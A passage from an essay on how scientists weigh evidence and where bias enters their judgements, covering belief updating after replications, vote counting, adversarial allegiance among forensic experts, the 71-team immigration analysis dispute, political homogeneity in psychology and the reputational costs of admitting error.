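Scientists who run replications themselves seem to make the opposite mistake. Protzko and Simons (2019), in *How do scientists update their beliefs?*, questioned researchers contributing to one or more of six multi-laboratory replication projects. The researchers gave their opinion of the original effect before collecting data, after seeing their own laboratory's result, and after seeing everyone's. A later conference abstract, *How do Researchers Update Their Beliefs?*, reports that the 214 researchers it covers changed their beliefs too much. Their belief in the effect fell sharply when a result was not statistically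 significant, and the size of the effect they had found made little difference.

A single laboratory's result rarely deserves that much weight. Suppose McDiarmid's imaginary psychologist, who is 85% sure of an effect and estimates its size at 0.25, repeats the experiment with 80 people and finds exactly 0.25. With so few people, the standard error is about 0.22, so the result is not significant. Under McDiarmid's model, she should still become slightly more confident, about 89% sure. A researcher who sees only the words "not significant" will become less confident.

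This mistake probably has little to do with wishful thinking, since these researchers had put work into testing the effect and some may well have hoped to confirm it. But the two studies are hard to compare, because McDiarmid's participants read a summary of a finished project with thousands of subjects, while the replicators began with a small sample they had collected themselves. Someone who lowers their confidence in an effect by a similar amount after every failed replication will lower it too little after a huge one and too much after a small one. That would produce both results, though nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

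*How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?* (2023) describes two experiments in which psychology researchers read about four studies of the same theory and reported how strongly they believed the theory. Only 1.6% of participants in the first experiment and 2.2% in the second combined the results by Bayesian inference. Many of the others counted how many studies had statistically significant results, a method statisticians call vote counting.

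Vote counting gives badly wrong answers when studies are small. Suppose that each of four experiments has a 50% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, and that two of the four come out significant. Counting significant results against non-significant ones gives a tie. But a significant result is ten times as likely if the effect is real as if it isn't, and a non-significant one is about half as likely, so the combined likelihood ratio is 10 × 10 × 0.53 × 0.53, or about 28. Someone who initially thought the effect had a 50% chance of being real should now put that chance at about 97%.

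The abstract originally stated that researchers overestimate the evidence in such cases. *Correction* (Van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues, 2025) changed this to "underestimate", which agrees with the example. The 2018 preprint *How do academics assess the results of multiple experiments?* had already reported that vote counting undervalues a theory when two or more results are significant. According to Tilburg University, Van den Akker worries that useful psychological treatments go unused as a result.

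The example assumes that the experimenters published all four results and did not p-hack, which means trying out analyses until something becomes significant. The participants believed the theory less when they suspected p-hacking. But they trusted replications whose plans had been registered in advance no more than others, even though registration makes p-hacking harder.

Vote counting could explain part of the shortfall that McDiarmid found. A reader who has seen one successful experiment and one failed replication may count them as a tie. In the map study, the replicators planned to test about 2,350 people, thirteen times as many as in the original experiment, so a correct calculation would give the replication much more weight.

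McDiarmid's other suggestion, that people might simply give too much weight to whatever they learn first, now looks less likely. *Do Researchers Anchor Their Beliefs on the Outcome of an Initial Study?* reports an experiment in which academics and undergraduates both gave the most weight to the study they read last. They lost more trust in an effect when a replication failed than when the first experiment failed, although the evidence was the same.

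### Does skill protect?

Research by Kahan and three colleagues on what they call motivated numeracy gives a reason to doubt that better statistical training would help. They showed about 1,100 Americans invented figures from a test of a skin cream. Of the people who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream seems to do harm, since 75% of users improved compared with 84% of non-users, but many people notice that 223 is the biggest number and conclude that the cream works.

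People who were good with numbers did much better on this problem. Kahan and his colleagues then presented the same figures as the effect of a gun control law on crime. Now numerate participants tended to find the right answer when it suited their politics, and otherwise often gave the tempting wrong one. As a result, the most numerate Democrats and Republicans disagreed the most. If referees behave the same way, a good statistician would be more likely to notice a flaw in a rival's analysis than the same flaw in a friend's.

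Later researchers have had mixed success in repeating this. Like Kahan, McKenna and Dunning found that people read gun control data more accurately when the answer suited their views. The claim that numerical skill makes this bias worse has held up less well. McDiarmid cites Ballarini and Sloman as evidence that analytical skill was unrelated to self-serving judgements. In 2023 Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand also found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample chosen to represent the US population. On current evidence, being good with numbers probably doesn't make people more partisan, but it doesn't reliably make them less so.

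Studies of scientists also have mixed results. Mahoney refers to an experiment that compared the logical reasoning of 30 scientists with that of 15 Protestant ministers who had relatively little education. The ministers looked for evidence against a hypothesis almost twice as often as the scientists. McDiarmid found that psychologists who said they knew more than their peers about confirmation bias and motivated reasoning updated their beliefs no better than the others. *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations* (Doebel and Hassani, 2023) reports that psychological scientists recognised weak experimental results better than undergraduates did, but their prior beliefs swayed their evaluations more.

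Biologists showed the reverse pattern in *How prior and p-value heuristics are used when interpreting data* (2023), where the most experienced relied less on their prior beliefs than beginners did. But biologists at every level called an ambiguous graph strong evidence if it came with a p-value, which measures how surprising the data would be if there were no effect, not how large the effect is. The paper treats the lower reliance on priors as a loss, since good reasoners should use what they already know. So experience may change which mistakes scientists make without making them better judges overall.

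Professional training does seem to reduce bias in the judgements it prepares people to make. Kahan and a different group of colleagues gave legal problems about the meaning of statutes to 253 sitting judges and 800 members of the public. The judges were as divided as the public over issues such as climate change and marijuana legalisation, but their cultural values did not affect how they interpreted the statutes, while the public's did. Practising lawyers were similar to judges, and law students were only a little less biased than the public.

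If scientists are like judges, they should be fairly impartial about studies in their own field, whatever their politics. McDiarmid's results are consistent with this, but Mahoney's are not. Scientists may be less impartial than judges, because a judge rarely has a personal stake in what a statute means. Kahan suspects that scientists are most prone to bias when a finding threatens their research group's standing as well as a theory, and that outsiders then struggle to tell this bias from ordinary scientific scepticism.

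Researchers with a stake in a question sometimes read the evidence differently from those without one. McDiarmid cites a 2012 study by Panagiotou and Ioannidis of how people interpreted a meta-analysis, which pools many studies, when the pooled results were inconsistent. Researchers whose own studies had found a significant effect were more likely than methodologists to believe that the association was strong. Their reputations were at stake, but they also knew their own studies better than the methodologists did and may have had good reasons to trust them.

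## Group loyalty, schools of thought and politics

Kahan suspects that scientists are most biased when a finding threatens their research group. He bases this on what he calls identity-protective cognition, in which people accept or reject evidence so as to stay in good standing with their group. Kahan used the idea to explain public disputes over issues such as climate change and gun control. One voter's opinion about the climate has no noticeable effect on the climate, but she can lose friends by disagreeing with them, so she gains more from agreeing than from being right.

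Other people rely on a researcher's judgement, and she can make her name by being right when her colleagues are wrong. But the people who share her theory may also referee her papers and hire her students. The economist David Card found that raising the minimum wage had only a minor effect on employment, and then stayed away from the subject, partly because the work "cost me a lot of friends". He said this in an interview quoted by Javdani and Chang (2023) in *Who said or what said?*, adding that some old acquaintances thought he had betrayed economics by publishing the work.

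A referee who thinks wrongly accepting a claim is as bad as wrongly rejecting it should accept any claim more than 50% likely to be true, like the sceptic's colleague in the telepathy example. Suppose she counts either mistake as a loss of 1, and accepting the claim also loses her some of her colleagues' esteem, which she counts as a loss of 0.5 whether or not the claim is true. She then does best to accept it only if it is more than 75% likely to be true. If she counts the loss of esteem as equal to the loss from a mistake, no evidence is enough. Referees presumably don't calculate this. On Kahan's account, the prospect of losing esteem affects them earlier and without their noticing, by making some objections seem stronger than others.

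If group loyalty affects how scientists judge evidence, they should judge the same evidence differently when they change sides, even if they have learned nothing new. Their judgement would not change this way if they were relying only on prior knowledge, so the best test is to assign people a side at random.

### Experts hired by one side

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues ran the cleanest test of this kind in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' case files, and led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. According to Big Think, the files came from four real criminal cases that were already over.

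The experts scored each offender on two widely used risk-assessment instruments, a checklist of psychopathic traits that requires considerable clinical judgement and another that relies mostly on recorded facts such as age and earlier convictions. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, especially on the psychopathy checklist. The largest gap was 0.85 of a standard deviation. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, instead of half the time.

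Records from real trials show a similar pattern, but lawyers can choose experts whose opinions they like. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that such records cannot explain why experts are partial. Murrie and colleagues assigned the experts to sides themselves, so the two groups should have had the same prior beliefs on average.

The experiment can't show whether the experts deceived themselves or knowingly gave the client what it wanted, but their later reactions suggest self-deception. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, Murrie and Boccaccini sent the participants their scores afterwards so they could see how they compared, and the experts still did not recognise their own bias. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* reports that forensic evaluators in surveys see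 more bias in their peers than in themselves, and that many think willpower and introspection can correct bias.

Taking a side can also change which evidence experts stress without changing their conclusion. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked participants to assess how credible a witness's statement was. Overall ratings did not differ significantly by side, but participants hired by the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the statement than those hired by the victim's side did. Otzipka and Volbert mention two likely causes, a sense of belonging to a team and tunnel vision, in which people attend to whatever fits their side's case.

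Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* describes research in which experts were more likely to favour their own side when the evidence was flawed. Because few studies are flawless, researchers may often have the opportunity to do the same.

Murrie's experts had no long history with the side they favoured, whereas researchers often have decades of history with theirs, so the effect might be stronger in research. It might also be weaker, because most research has no paying client who obviously wants a certain answer.

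### Schools of psychotherapy

Psychotherapy researchers have studied their own loyalties more than most scientists have. They call a researcher's attachment to one of the treatments in a trial "researcher allegiance", and it often arises because the researcher developed the treatment or trained in it. In 1999 Lester Luborsky and colleagues examined 29 studies that compared therapies and found that researchers' allegiance correlated at 0.85 with which treatment did better, so someone who knew only the researchers' preferences could usually have guessed the result.

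Later estimates are much lower. In 2013 Thomas Munder and colleagues combined 30 meta-analyses of the question and found an average correlation of about 0.26. A correlation of that size would account for about 7% of the variation in results, compared with about 72% for a correlation of 0.85.

Neither figure measures how much of the link is due to bias. A therapist may prefer a treatment because she has seen it work better, and the trial may favour it for the same reason. Allegiance can also affect a trial without affecting how anyone weighs evidence. A researcher who believes in a therapy will probably train its therapists well and give patients a full course, while the rival treatment may be a reduced version that its own practitioners would not recognise. The favoured therapy then does work better in that trial. The researcher could analyse her data correctly and still mislead readers,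 and a referee who saw only the paper might not notice.

### The politics of a conclusion

Experimenters can vary the political slant of what scientists read, though they cannot randomly assign scientists' politics. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes an experiment published in 1975 by Abramowitz, Gomes and Abramowitz. Each psychologist reviewed one of two manuscripts comparing the mental well-being of students who had occupied a campus building with that of other students at the same university. The manuscripts were identical except that the activists had better well-being in one and worse in the other. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript significantly higher when the activists had better well-being.

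Those psychologists may also have expected activists to be healthier, so the experiment has the same problem as the death penalty studies. In *Ideological biases in research evaluations?*, Finseraas and colleagues (2022) asked Norwegian researchers to evaluate an invented study of relations between an ethnic majority and minorities. Some read that the results supported contact theory, which holds that people from different groups get on better when they meet. Others read that the results supported conflict theory, which emphasises competition between groups. Contact theory has the more left-liberal implications. Researchers who read the contact conclusion rated the design's quality and relevance higher, although the design was the same in both versions.

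The researchers showed no such difference when they evaluated a study on a topic without political associations. A general liking for positive or tidy results, which might explain the findings of Emerson and colleagues about medical reviewers, therefore can't explain the difference. Expectation still could, since social scientists may think that contact theory has more evidence behind it. And because Norwegian social scientists mostly lean left, the experiment provides little evidence about whether conservative researchers do the same in reverse.

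Javdani and Chang asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with 15 statements, mostly by prominent mainstream economists. They kept the content of each statement the same but attributed it to a mainstream figure, to someone less mainstream, or to no one. Replacing the mainstream name with a less mainstream one lowered agreement by 22% of a standard deviation on average, and the effect appeared for 12 of the 15 statements. Removing the name lowered agreement by 35% of a standard deviation, and did so for all 15.

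At the end of the survey, 82% of the economists said that people should judge a statement only by its content, while 18% said they would consider both the content and the author. Most of the economists therefore did not follow their own rule, whatever the reason.

Javdani and Chang interpret the results as clear evidence of ideological bias and of bias towards authority, but the authority bias is easier to see in their data. If economists were mainly hostile to rival schools, they should have agreed less with a statement under an outsider's name than with an anonymous one. They agreed more, by about 13% of a standard deviation. They seem to have given credit to any recognisable name, and more to a mainstream one. That could be loyalty to a school, but trusting a source with a good record is reasonable, as Druckman and McGrath argued about climate scientists. Agreeing with a broad statement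 about fairness or globalisation is also different from judging a piece of evidence.

Javdani and Chang describe a study in which Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu used campaign donations and signed petitions to learn which phrases in academic articles go with left-wing or right-wing views. They then predicted economists' politics from their writing, and the predictions correlated with the size of the effects those economists reported on policy questions. But the research may have shaped the politics, since an economist whose studies keep finding that taxes discourage work has a reason to vote for lower taxes.

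Two analyses of the same survey reached different conclusions about whether economists are politically divided. Gordon and Dahl studied how 51 economists from leading American departments answered policy questions, and found no sign of a split between conservatives and liberals. Van Gunten and colleagues analysed the same answers with a different model. They also found broad consensus, but with a consistent ideological dimension that matched the economists' parties, departments and friendships.

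### Seventy-one teams and one question

A major recent dispute about politics in research concerns an experiment in which many teams analysed the same data. In 2018 the social scientists Nate Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke and Alexander Wuttke invited researchers to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as state health care and pensions. Each team first reproduced a well-known study by Brady and Finnigan, which had found no effect, and then extended the analysis as it thought best, using several decades of international survey data. A later analysis of their results covers 158 researchers in 71 teams, who produced 1,253 estimates ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

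Before the teams saw any data, each researcher rated whether the country where they lived should make its immigration laws tougher or more relaxed, on a scale from 0 (tougher) to 6 (more relaxed). Nearly half chose 5 or 6, only 7.7% chose 1 or 2, and nobody chose 0. In 2022 Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke reported that the researchers' characteristics did not explain why the teams' results differed.

The economist George Borjas then reanalysed the data with Breznau and disagreed with that conclusion. They classified a team as pro-immigration if more than half its members had chosen 5 or 6, and as anti-immigration if at least one had chosen 1 or 2. They counted the two teams that met both conditions as pro-immigration. The teams estimated how support for social programmes changes as the immigrant share of the population rises, and a positive estimate means support grows.

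| | Anti-immigration teams | Moderate teams | Pro-immigration teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 9 | 31 | 31 |
| Average estimate | −0.019 | −0.008 | 0.014 |
| Adjusted difference from moderate teams | −0.057 | – | 0.027 |
| Share of estimates significantly negative | 11.9% | – | 2.8% |
| Share of estimates significantly positive | 3.7% | – | 5.9% |
| Other researchers' rating of the methods | 0.03 | 0.35 | −0.33 |

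Borjas and Breznau adjusted the estimates for each team's size, skills, experience and academic disciplines. This widened the gap between the estimates of pro-immigration and anti-immigration teams from 0.033 to 0.085 (standard error 0.031). The adjusted gap is about two-thirds of the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of all the estimates.

They traced most of the gap to five choices: whether to combine attitudes to different programmes into one score, whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by yearly arrivals, whether to use a multilevel model (which allows for survey answers from the same country and year resembling one another), whether to include every available country, and whether to use the 2016 survey. The teams used 58 combinations of these choices. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the most negative estimates,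 and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the most positive ones.

To measure how much the choices mattered, Borjas and Breznau replaced each estimate with the average for all the models that used the same combination. This reduced the adjusted gap between the two camps from 0.085 to 0.058, which is 68% of the original. The share was 54% with a different measure of the teams' politics. Both percentages are probably too high. There were 58 combinations and only 71 teams, so some combinations must have come from one or two teams, and the average for a combination that only one team used is that team's own result.

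Borjas and Breznau argue that the 2022 analysis missed the link because it held the teams' methods constant. If researchers' politics affect their results by affecting their choice of methods, comparing only teams that chose the same methods will hide the effect. This argument is right in principle. A study of whether a boss's favouritism affects pay would also find little if it compared only employees whom the boss had given the same job.

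Other participants reviewed and scored each model's methods from a description, without knowing its authors or results. Both politically committed groups scored lower than the moderates, and the pro-immigration teams scored lowest. Borjas and Breznau thought the reviewers might have been rewarding conventional methods, which tended to reproduce the original finding of no effect. An unconventional method could still be better.

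The experiment might also be better than most at separating wanting a result from expecting it. Celniker's participants mostly expected what they wanted. Borjas and Breznau (2024), in *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, an earlier version of the paper, report that the researchers' attitudes to immigration correlated at only −0.08 with the answer they expected. Most expected immigration to reduce support for social programmes somewhat. Controlling for this expectation did not change the gap between the teams, and the expectation had no significant effect on their results. If the gap is real, it is hard to attribute to prior beliefs about the answer.

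But it is not obvious which result a supporter of immigration would want, and nobody asked the researchers which one they hoped for. Borjas and Breznau treat a positive effect on support for welfare as the welcome result, because social scientists consider such support a sign of social cohesion. A commenter on a blog post about the dispute pointed out that libertarians sometimes favour immigration because they hope it will weaken support for the welfare state.

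The data also don't show how the teams arrived at their methods, because the experiment recorded only the models they submitted, not the ones they tried and dropped. Borjas and Breznau suggest that researchers might stop looking once they find an appealing result that makes a good story, as Ditto's account of quick acceptance would predict.

### Why four teams matter

The sociologists Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the published numbers but concluded that the link between politics and results was a statistical artefact. They object mainly to the adjustment for discipline, which makes a small difference between the political camps large and also removes four teams from the comparison.

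An adjustment can legitimately bring out a hidden difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are two disciplines and ten teams in each:

| | Pro-immigration teams | Other teams | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline A | 8 teams, average −0.01 | 2 teams, average −0.09 | 0.08 |
| Discipline B | 2 teams, average 0.07 | 8 teams, average −0.01 | 0.08 |
| Both together | 0.006 | −0.026 | 0.032 |

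Within each discipline, pro-immigration teams report estimates 0.08 higher than other teams do. The overall gap is only 0.032 because most pro-immigration teams work in discipline A, whose usual methods give lower figures. Statisticians use the term suppression for cases like this, where the difference between disciplines hides part of the difference between camps.

Suppression is rare and often results from a badly specified model. According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post that describes the critique, Auspurg and Brüderl complain that Borjas and Breznau never explained why discipline should act as a suppressor. They did justify adjusting for discipline, on the grounds that training influences both a researcher's politics and methods. But to explain the suppression, they would have to show that, for reasons unrelated to politics, disciplines with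 more supporters of immigration use methods that produce lower estimates.

The adjustment also depends on how the analyst sorts teams into disciplines. About half of the teams mixed disciplines, so Borjas and Breznau created separate categories for various mixtures. A team that is alone in its category has no other team to be compared with, so its results don't affect the estimated gap. In the invented example, suppose that a third pro-immigration team in discipline B reports −0.05. The pro-immigration average in that discipline falls from 0.07 to 0.03, and the gap there falls from 0.08 to 0.04. If the analyst instead puts this team in its own category, the gap stays at 0.08.

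Auspurg and Brüderl found that this had happened to four teams, which had produced 80 estimates, and that their results contradicted the claim of political bias. When they coded disciplines in a way that brought the four teams back, the effect of politics was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they constructed the outcome and weighted the estimates as Breznau had in the 2022 paper. Of the 84 models they estimated, only the published one and two close variants showed a significant effect.

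Borjas and Breznau replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) that their critics had offered nothing that required a correction, and that the charge of a coding error was "simply false". They may be right that it was not an error, since their 2024 paper described how they sorted the disciplines. But either way, a result that depends on leaving out 4 of 71 teams is fragile.

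Borjas and Breznau had also run 883 variations of their analysis, and politics had a statistically significant effect in 88% of them. Both this result and the critics' 81 failures out of 84 can be true, because each pair of authors chose which variations to include. The 883 models combined the choices in Borjas and Breznau's own tables, so many of them shared whatever was wrong with the original. One of their checks used 28 categories to cover every mixture of disciplines, with an average of about two and a half teams in each, so it probably isolated more teams, not fewer.

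Borjas and Breznau also used a generous standard of significance, counting a result if it would arise by chance less than 10% of the time, where many fields use 5%. The statistician Andrew Gelman mocked this in *The new rule in economics* (2026), and noted that a table in their reply starred results at the 20% level. A reader told him that economists have long used the 10% level for weak results. Gelman does not think any threshold should decide whether an effect exists. He complained that the data are noisy and that Borjas and Breznau should have said so plainly.

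In the preprint version of their reply, Borjas and Breznau raised the possibility that their critics, Auspurg and Brüderl, were biased. Auspurg and Brüderl had published checks of more than ten studies and found every one fragile, which Borjas and Breznau thought unlikely unless something besides the evidence was influencing the work. But people who check studies tend to pick ones they already doubt, and the critics' motives can't change whether the four teams counted. Both sides had also published on the question themselves. Breznau had co-written a study that found immigration reduced support for welfare, while Auspurg and Brüderl had co-written one that found no effect.

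The critics' estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it may also be indistinguishable from a sizeable effect, especially with nine teams on one side, so it does not show that politics had no influence. The blog post about the critique goes too far in suggesting that the data show there was no detectable bias to worry about. Borjas and Breznau described their evidence as exploratory and cautioned that the effect could be anything from small to large. After the exchange, the experiment gives at most weak evidence that researchers' politics affected their results.

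### What a decisive study would need

The first requirement is many more teams with minority views. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% level, a study needs a standard error about a third the size of the gap. With a standard error of 0.031, the immigration experiment could reliably detect a gap of about 0.085, which is what Borjas and Breznau reported, but not one much smaller. Small studies with low power also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect.

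Detecting the unadjusted gap of 0.033 would take a standard error of about 0.012. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of teams, organisers would need about 490 teams with the same mixture of views, or about 100 from each camp if they could recruit the two equally. Few projects of this kind have come near that. Huntington-Klein and Pörtner (2025) recruited 146 teams, and the largest comparable project that Borjas and Breznau mention, on financial markets, had 164. Because fewer than one researcher in twelve in the field admits to opposing immigration, organisers might have to recruit from outside universities.

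The organisers should also decide how to classify disciplines, weight the estimates and define the two camps before seeing any results. If Borjas and Breznau had done this, the argument over the four teams could have been about whether the plan was sensible rather than whether it was chosen to suit the outcome.

Researchers' answers about their politics need more protection. Participants in the immigration experiment knew that the organisers would see their answers, and some opponents of immigration may have claimed to be moderates. The organisers should ask each researcher for her views on policy, and also which result she expects and which she would like.

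A record of every model each team ran, including abandoned ones, would show whether researchers stopped sooner when the results pleased them. Huntington-Klein and Pörtner's method could help to locate the bias. Their teams repeated one task three times, first with few restrictions, then with a shared research design, and finally with data the organisers had cleaned. If the political gap closed only when everyone used the same design, that would support Borjas and Breznau's explanation.

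Even then, researchers' politics would not be randomly assigned. Organisers could get round this by disguising the data so that some teams believed a positive number was favourable to immigration and others believed the opposite, much as Mahoney swapped the labels on his groups of children. If the same people made different choices depending on what they thought the numbers meant, prior training could not explain the difference. Giving the teams a second question with no political meaning would show whether they disagreed just as much on it.

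### A field with few conservatives

In *A Model of Political Bias in Social Science Research*, the psychologists Honeycutt and Jussim (2020) argue that politically one-sided membership distorts a field even if its members are no more biased than other people. They note that in 2019 conservatives made up 4% of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the main professional organisation for that branch of psychology, compared with 35% of the American public. More recently, Baum, Endara and Paulson (2026) linked voter registrations to salary records at 33 American state universities and found that academics were more likely than the public to be Democrats, especially in the humanities and social sciences.

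Honeycutt and Jussim think politics can influence research at several stages, from who joins the field to which findings end up in textbooks. Conservative students may see no professors who share their views, report hostility in class and choose other careers, which makes the field more one-sided for the next generation. Researchers may avoid questions whose answers their colleagues would dislike, partly because they fear for their careers. A wrong conclusion that flatters the majority can then last for decades, because nobody has much reason to test it.

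According to Honeycutt and Jussim, social psychologists believed for years that conservatives were more biased than liberals, until a meta-analysis by Ditto and colleagues found the two sides about equally biased. At a conference session in 2019, researchers debated whether conservatives were more biased or the sides were equal. Honeycutt and Jussim noticed that no one had proposed that liberals were more biased.

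Politics can also affect how psychologists measure personality. Liberals usually score higher on openness to experience, a broad personality trait. One questionnaire item for this trait says that we should look to religious authorities for decisions on moral issues, and agreeing with it lowers a person's score. Conservatives tend to be more religious, so part of the difference in openness may come from this item. Suppose that liberals and conservatives are equally open in every other respect, and that the scale averages ten items, each scored from 1 to 5. If religious people score 2 points lower on this item, and 60% of conservatives but only 30% of liberals are religious, conservatives will average 0.06 points lower on the whole scale. The difference is small, but it would appear consistently in large samples.

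These examples show how a bias could arise more than how common it is. Honeycutt and Jussim chose them to support their argument, and a critic could presumably list well-established findings that liberals dislike. Honeycutt and Jussim also suspect that social psychologists will resist the charge of bias because it threatens their professional group, but they concede that people would also resist a charge they believed was unfair.

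Campaigners have since made the subject more political. *Truth, Trust, and the Case for Viewpoint Diversity* answers a critic who objects that conservative activists have long used "intellectual diversity" to attack universities, and that the Trump administration now uses it to threaten their independence. Even if the critic is right about the activists, that doesn't settle whether research is distorted when most researchers in a field share the same politics.

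If political bias affects how psychologists check each other's work, findings that suit liberals might be less reliable, because colleagues would have checked them less strictly. Diego Reinero and colleagues tested this in a 2020 study. The team included researchers who disagreed about whether psychology had a problem with political bias. They took 194 psychology papers whose findings other researchers had tried to replicate, and asked doctoral students and members of the American public to rate how liberal or conservative each paper's findings were. The direction of the slant did not predict whether a finding replicated, and the raters' own politics made no difference. However, the team found modest evidence that strongly slanted findings replicated less often, whichever side they suited.

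This counts against the simplest form of the argument, that liberal psychologists accept weak studies they agree with. It is less relevant to the other forms. A personality test with a slanted question will give the same slanted result each time, so a replication would succeed. Replications also cannot show which questions no one asked, or whether a field with more conservatives would check each side's findings better.

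Replicating a study does not test whether it describes people with a political slant. Orly Eitan and colleagues looked for such slant in a 2018 study of social psychology abstracts. They found that authors described conservatives more negatively than liberals and more often treated conservatism as the thing that needed explaining. Before seeing the results, other scientists had predicted both differences but expected them to be larger.

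## Pride and fear: reputation, careers and unwelcome findings

Pride may make a researcher dread a result that none of her colleagues would mind, such as one showing that her best-known finding was a mistake or that she ran a careless experiment. She may also fear results that could get her punished, hurt other people or help her opponents.

Pride or fear might change what a researcher believes, which is motivated reasoning, or only what she says, publishes or chooses to study. A psychologist who privately thinks her famous effect is an error but tells nobody is not deceiving herself. Most of the evidence on pride and fear comes from surveys and individual cases. Surveys are much better at detecting silence than motivated reasoning, because people can report what they keep quiet about but can't report self-deception they are unaware of.

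### Kahneman's retreat on priming

Kahneman publicly retracted his chapter on behavioural priming and admitted that his broader view of the mind had not changed.

Kahneman had been deeply committed to the priming studies. He argued that belief in results is not optional when a large and varied body of published evidence supports them. When a former student doubted the study of old age and walking speed and wanted to repeat it, by his own account he advised her not to try. He told her that they would both fail, because such experiments needed a kind of directing skill that John Bargh, who ran the study, had and they lacked. If someone thinks a replication is equally likely to fail whether or not the effect is real, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 1 and cannot change their mind about the effect. Kahneman later thought his advice to the student was probably another error of judgement.

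Whether he should have changed his broader view depends on what else supported it. Suppose other research gave it odds of 4 to 1, and he gave the priming studies a combined likelihood ratio of 5. He would have been about 95% sure of his view, and should have returned to 80% after losing the studies. If his view rested mainly on other evidence, he was right to keep it, but he had been wrong to think the priming studies were important to it.

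Ross's experiment with the suicide notes suggests that pride may not be the reason. But Kahneman also describes his own attachments. He says he accepts challenges to his theories only from experiments "done my way", and he traces his tastes in psychological theory to his early twenties. This account fits his dispute with Treisman.

Kahneman wrote to a number of priming researchers, warning of a "train-wreck" that would hurt their students' job prospects. He suggested that each laboratory replicate another's favourite result, but hardly anyone agreed. He concluded that they believed their findings but were not sure they could reproduce them and did not want to take the risk.

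On this reading, fear affected what they studied more than what they believed. But their refusal is weak evidence that they had private doubts. If a researcher's usual experiment has a 50% chance of detecting a real effect, she could be certain of the effect and still have an even chance of failing publicly. Someone leaked Kahneman's letter to *Nature*, some social psychologists questioned his motives, and he lost many friends.

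### What it costs to admit a mistake

Scientists may overestimate how much they would lose by being wrong. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists, mostly psychologists, to imagine that a large independent study had failed to replicate a finding. Half were asked to think of a finding of their own that they were proud of, and half to think of someone else's. In some versions, the original scientist then wrote online that the evidence suggested the finding was wrong. In others, the scientist questioned the replication and stood by the finding.

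Participants then answered 15 questions about the scientist's reputation, such as whether people would suspect questionable research practices or avoid collaborating. The average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5 where higher means a worse reputation, were:

| | Expected for oneself | Given to another scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted the mistake | 2.85 | 2.09 |
| Stood by the finding | 2.90 | 2.38 |

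Scientists expected colleagues to judge them more harshly for a failure than they judged someone else for the same failure. They thought better of a scientist who admitted the mistake, but those imagining their own failure expected an admission to make almost no difference overall. They expected it to make colleagues more suspicious of their other work, when in fact it made colleagues less suspicious.

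The right-hand column does not measure an actual loss of reputation. Participants who imagined their own failure predicted how "other scientists" would react, while the rest gave their own reactions. The same gap would therefore appear if participants thought they were kinder than their colleagues, even if they predicted those colleagues' reactions correctly. Many participants also came through Twitter, where supporters of replication were probably overrepresented. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* counters that such fears may be well founded, citing a survey in which Americans evaluated an imaginary researcher before and after hearing about replications. Neither study followed real scientists to see whether they lost jobs or grants.

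Fetterman and Sassenberg did find one small sign of a change in attitude. People who had imagined a failed replication of their own work were slightly less favourable to the replication movement (2.43 on a five-point scale) than people who had imagined a failed replication of someone else's (2.19). Participants were randomly assigned, so the two groups should have started with the same views on average. But valuing replication in general is different from weighing a particular result.

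Actual admissions of error are rarer. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) describes the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which invited psychologists to declare publicly that they had lost confidence in one of their own published findings because of a flaw for which they took responsibility. The project received 13 statements, seven of which described some form of p-hacking.

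Several of the statements show how wanting a particular result can affect an analysis. Christopher Chabris reported that chess masters recognise positions better with the right half of the brain. He now says that he tried several rules for discarding unusual data and chose an uncommon one that gave the result he had predicted. In a study of extraverts, Richard Lucas excluded participants who seemed to have misunderstood his instructions. He still finds the reason convincing, but says that nobody would have looked for misunderstandings if the results had come out as hoped. Ditto's account of quick acceptance predicts this. The project's organisers stress that p-hacking need not involve any intention to mislead, and some contributors attribute theirs to a poor grasp of statistics at the time. In such cases, wanting a particular result probably changed what the researchers believed, at least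 for some years.

Researchers can also admit an error quickly. Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine had reported that women's taste in make-up followed their testosterone levels. A colleague who planned to use their data in a workshop questioned the statistical model. Jones and DeBruine looked into it for a couple of days, agreed, and asked the journal to retract the paper.

Rohrer and colleagues also ran an anonymous survey, which 316 scientists completed. Of these, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, but only 17% of the cases they described were on public record. The others gave these reasons for not going public:

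| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Not sure enough about the loss of confidence | 68% |
| The finding had attracted little attention | 46% |
| It might hurt co-authors' feelings | 33% |
| No suitable place to say so | 25% |
| Unsure how best to communicate it | 25% |
| Worry about how others would see it | 24% |

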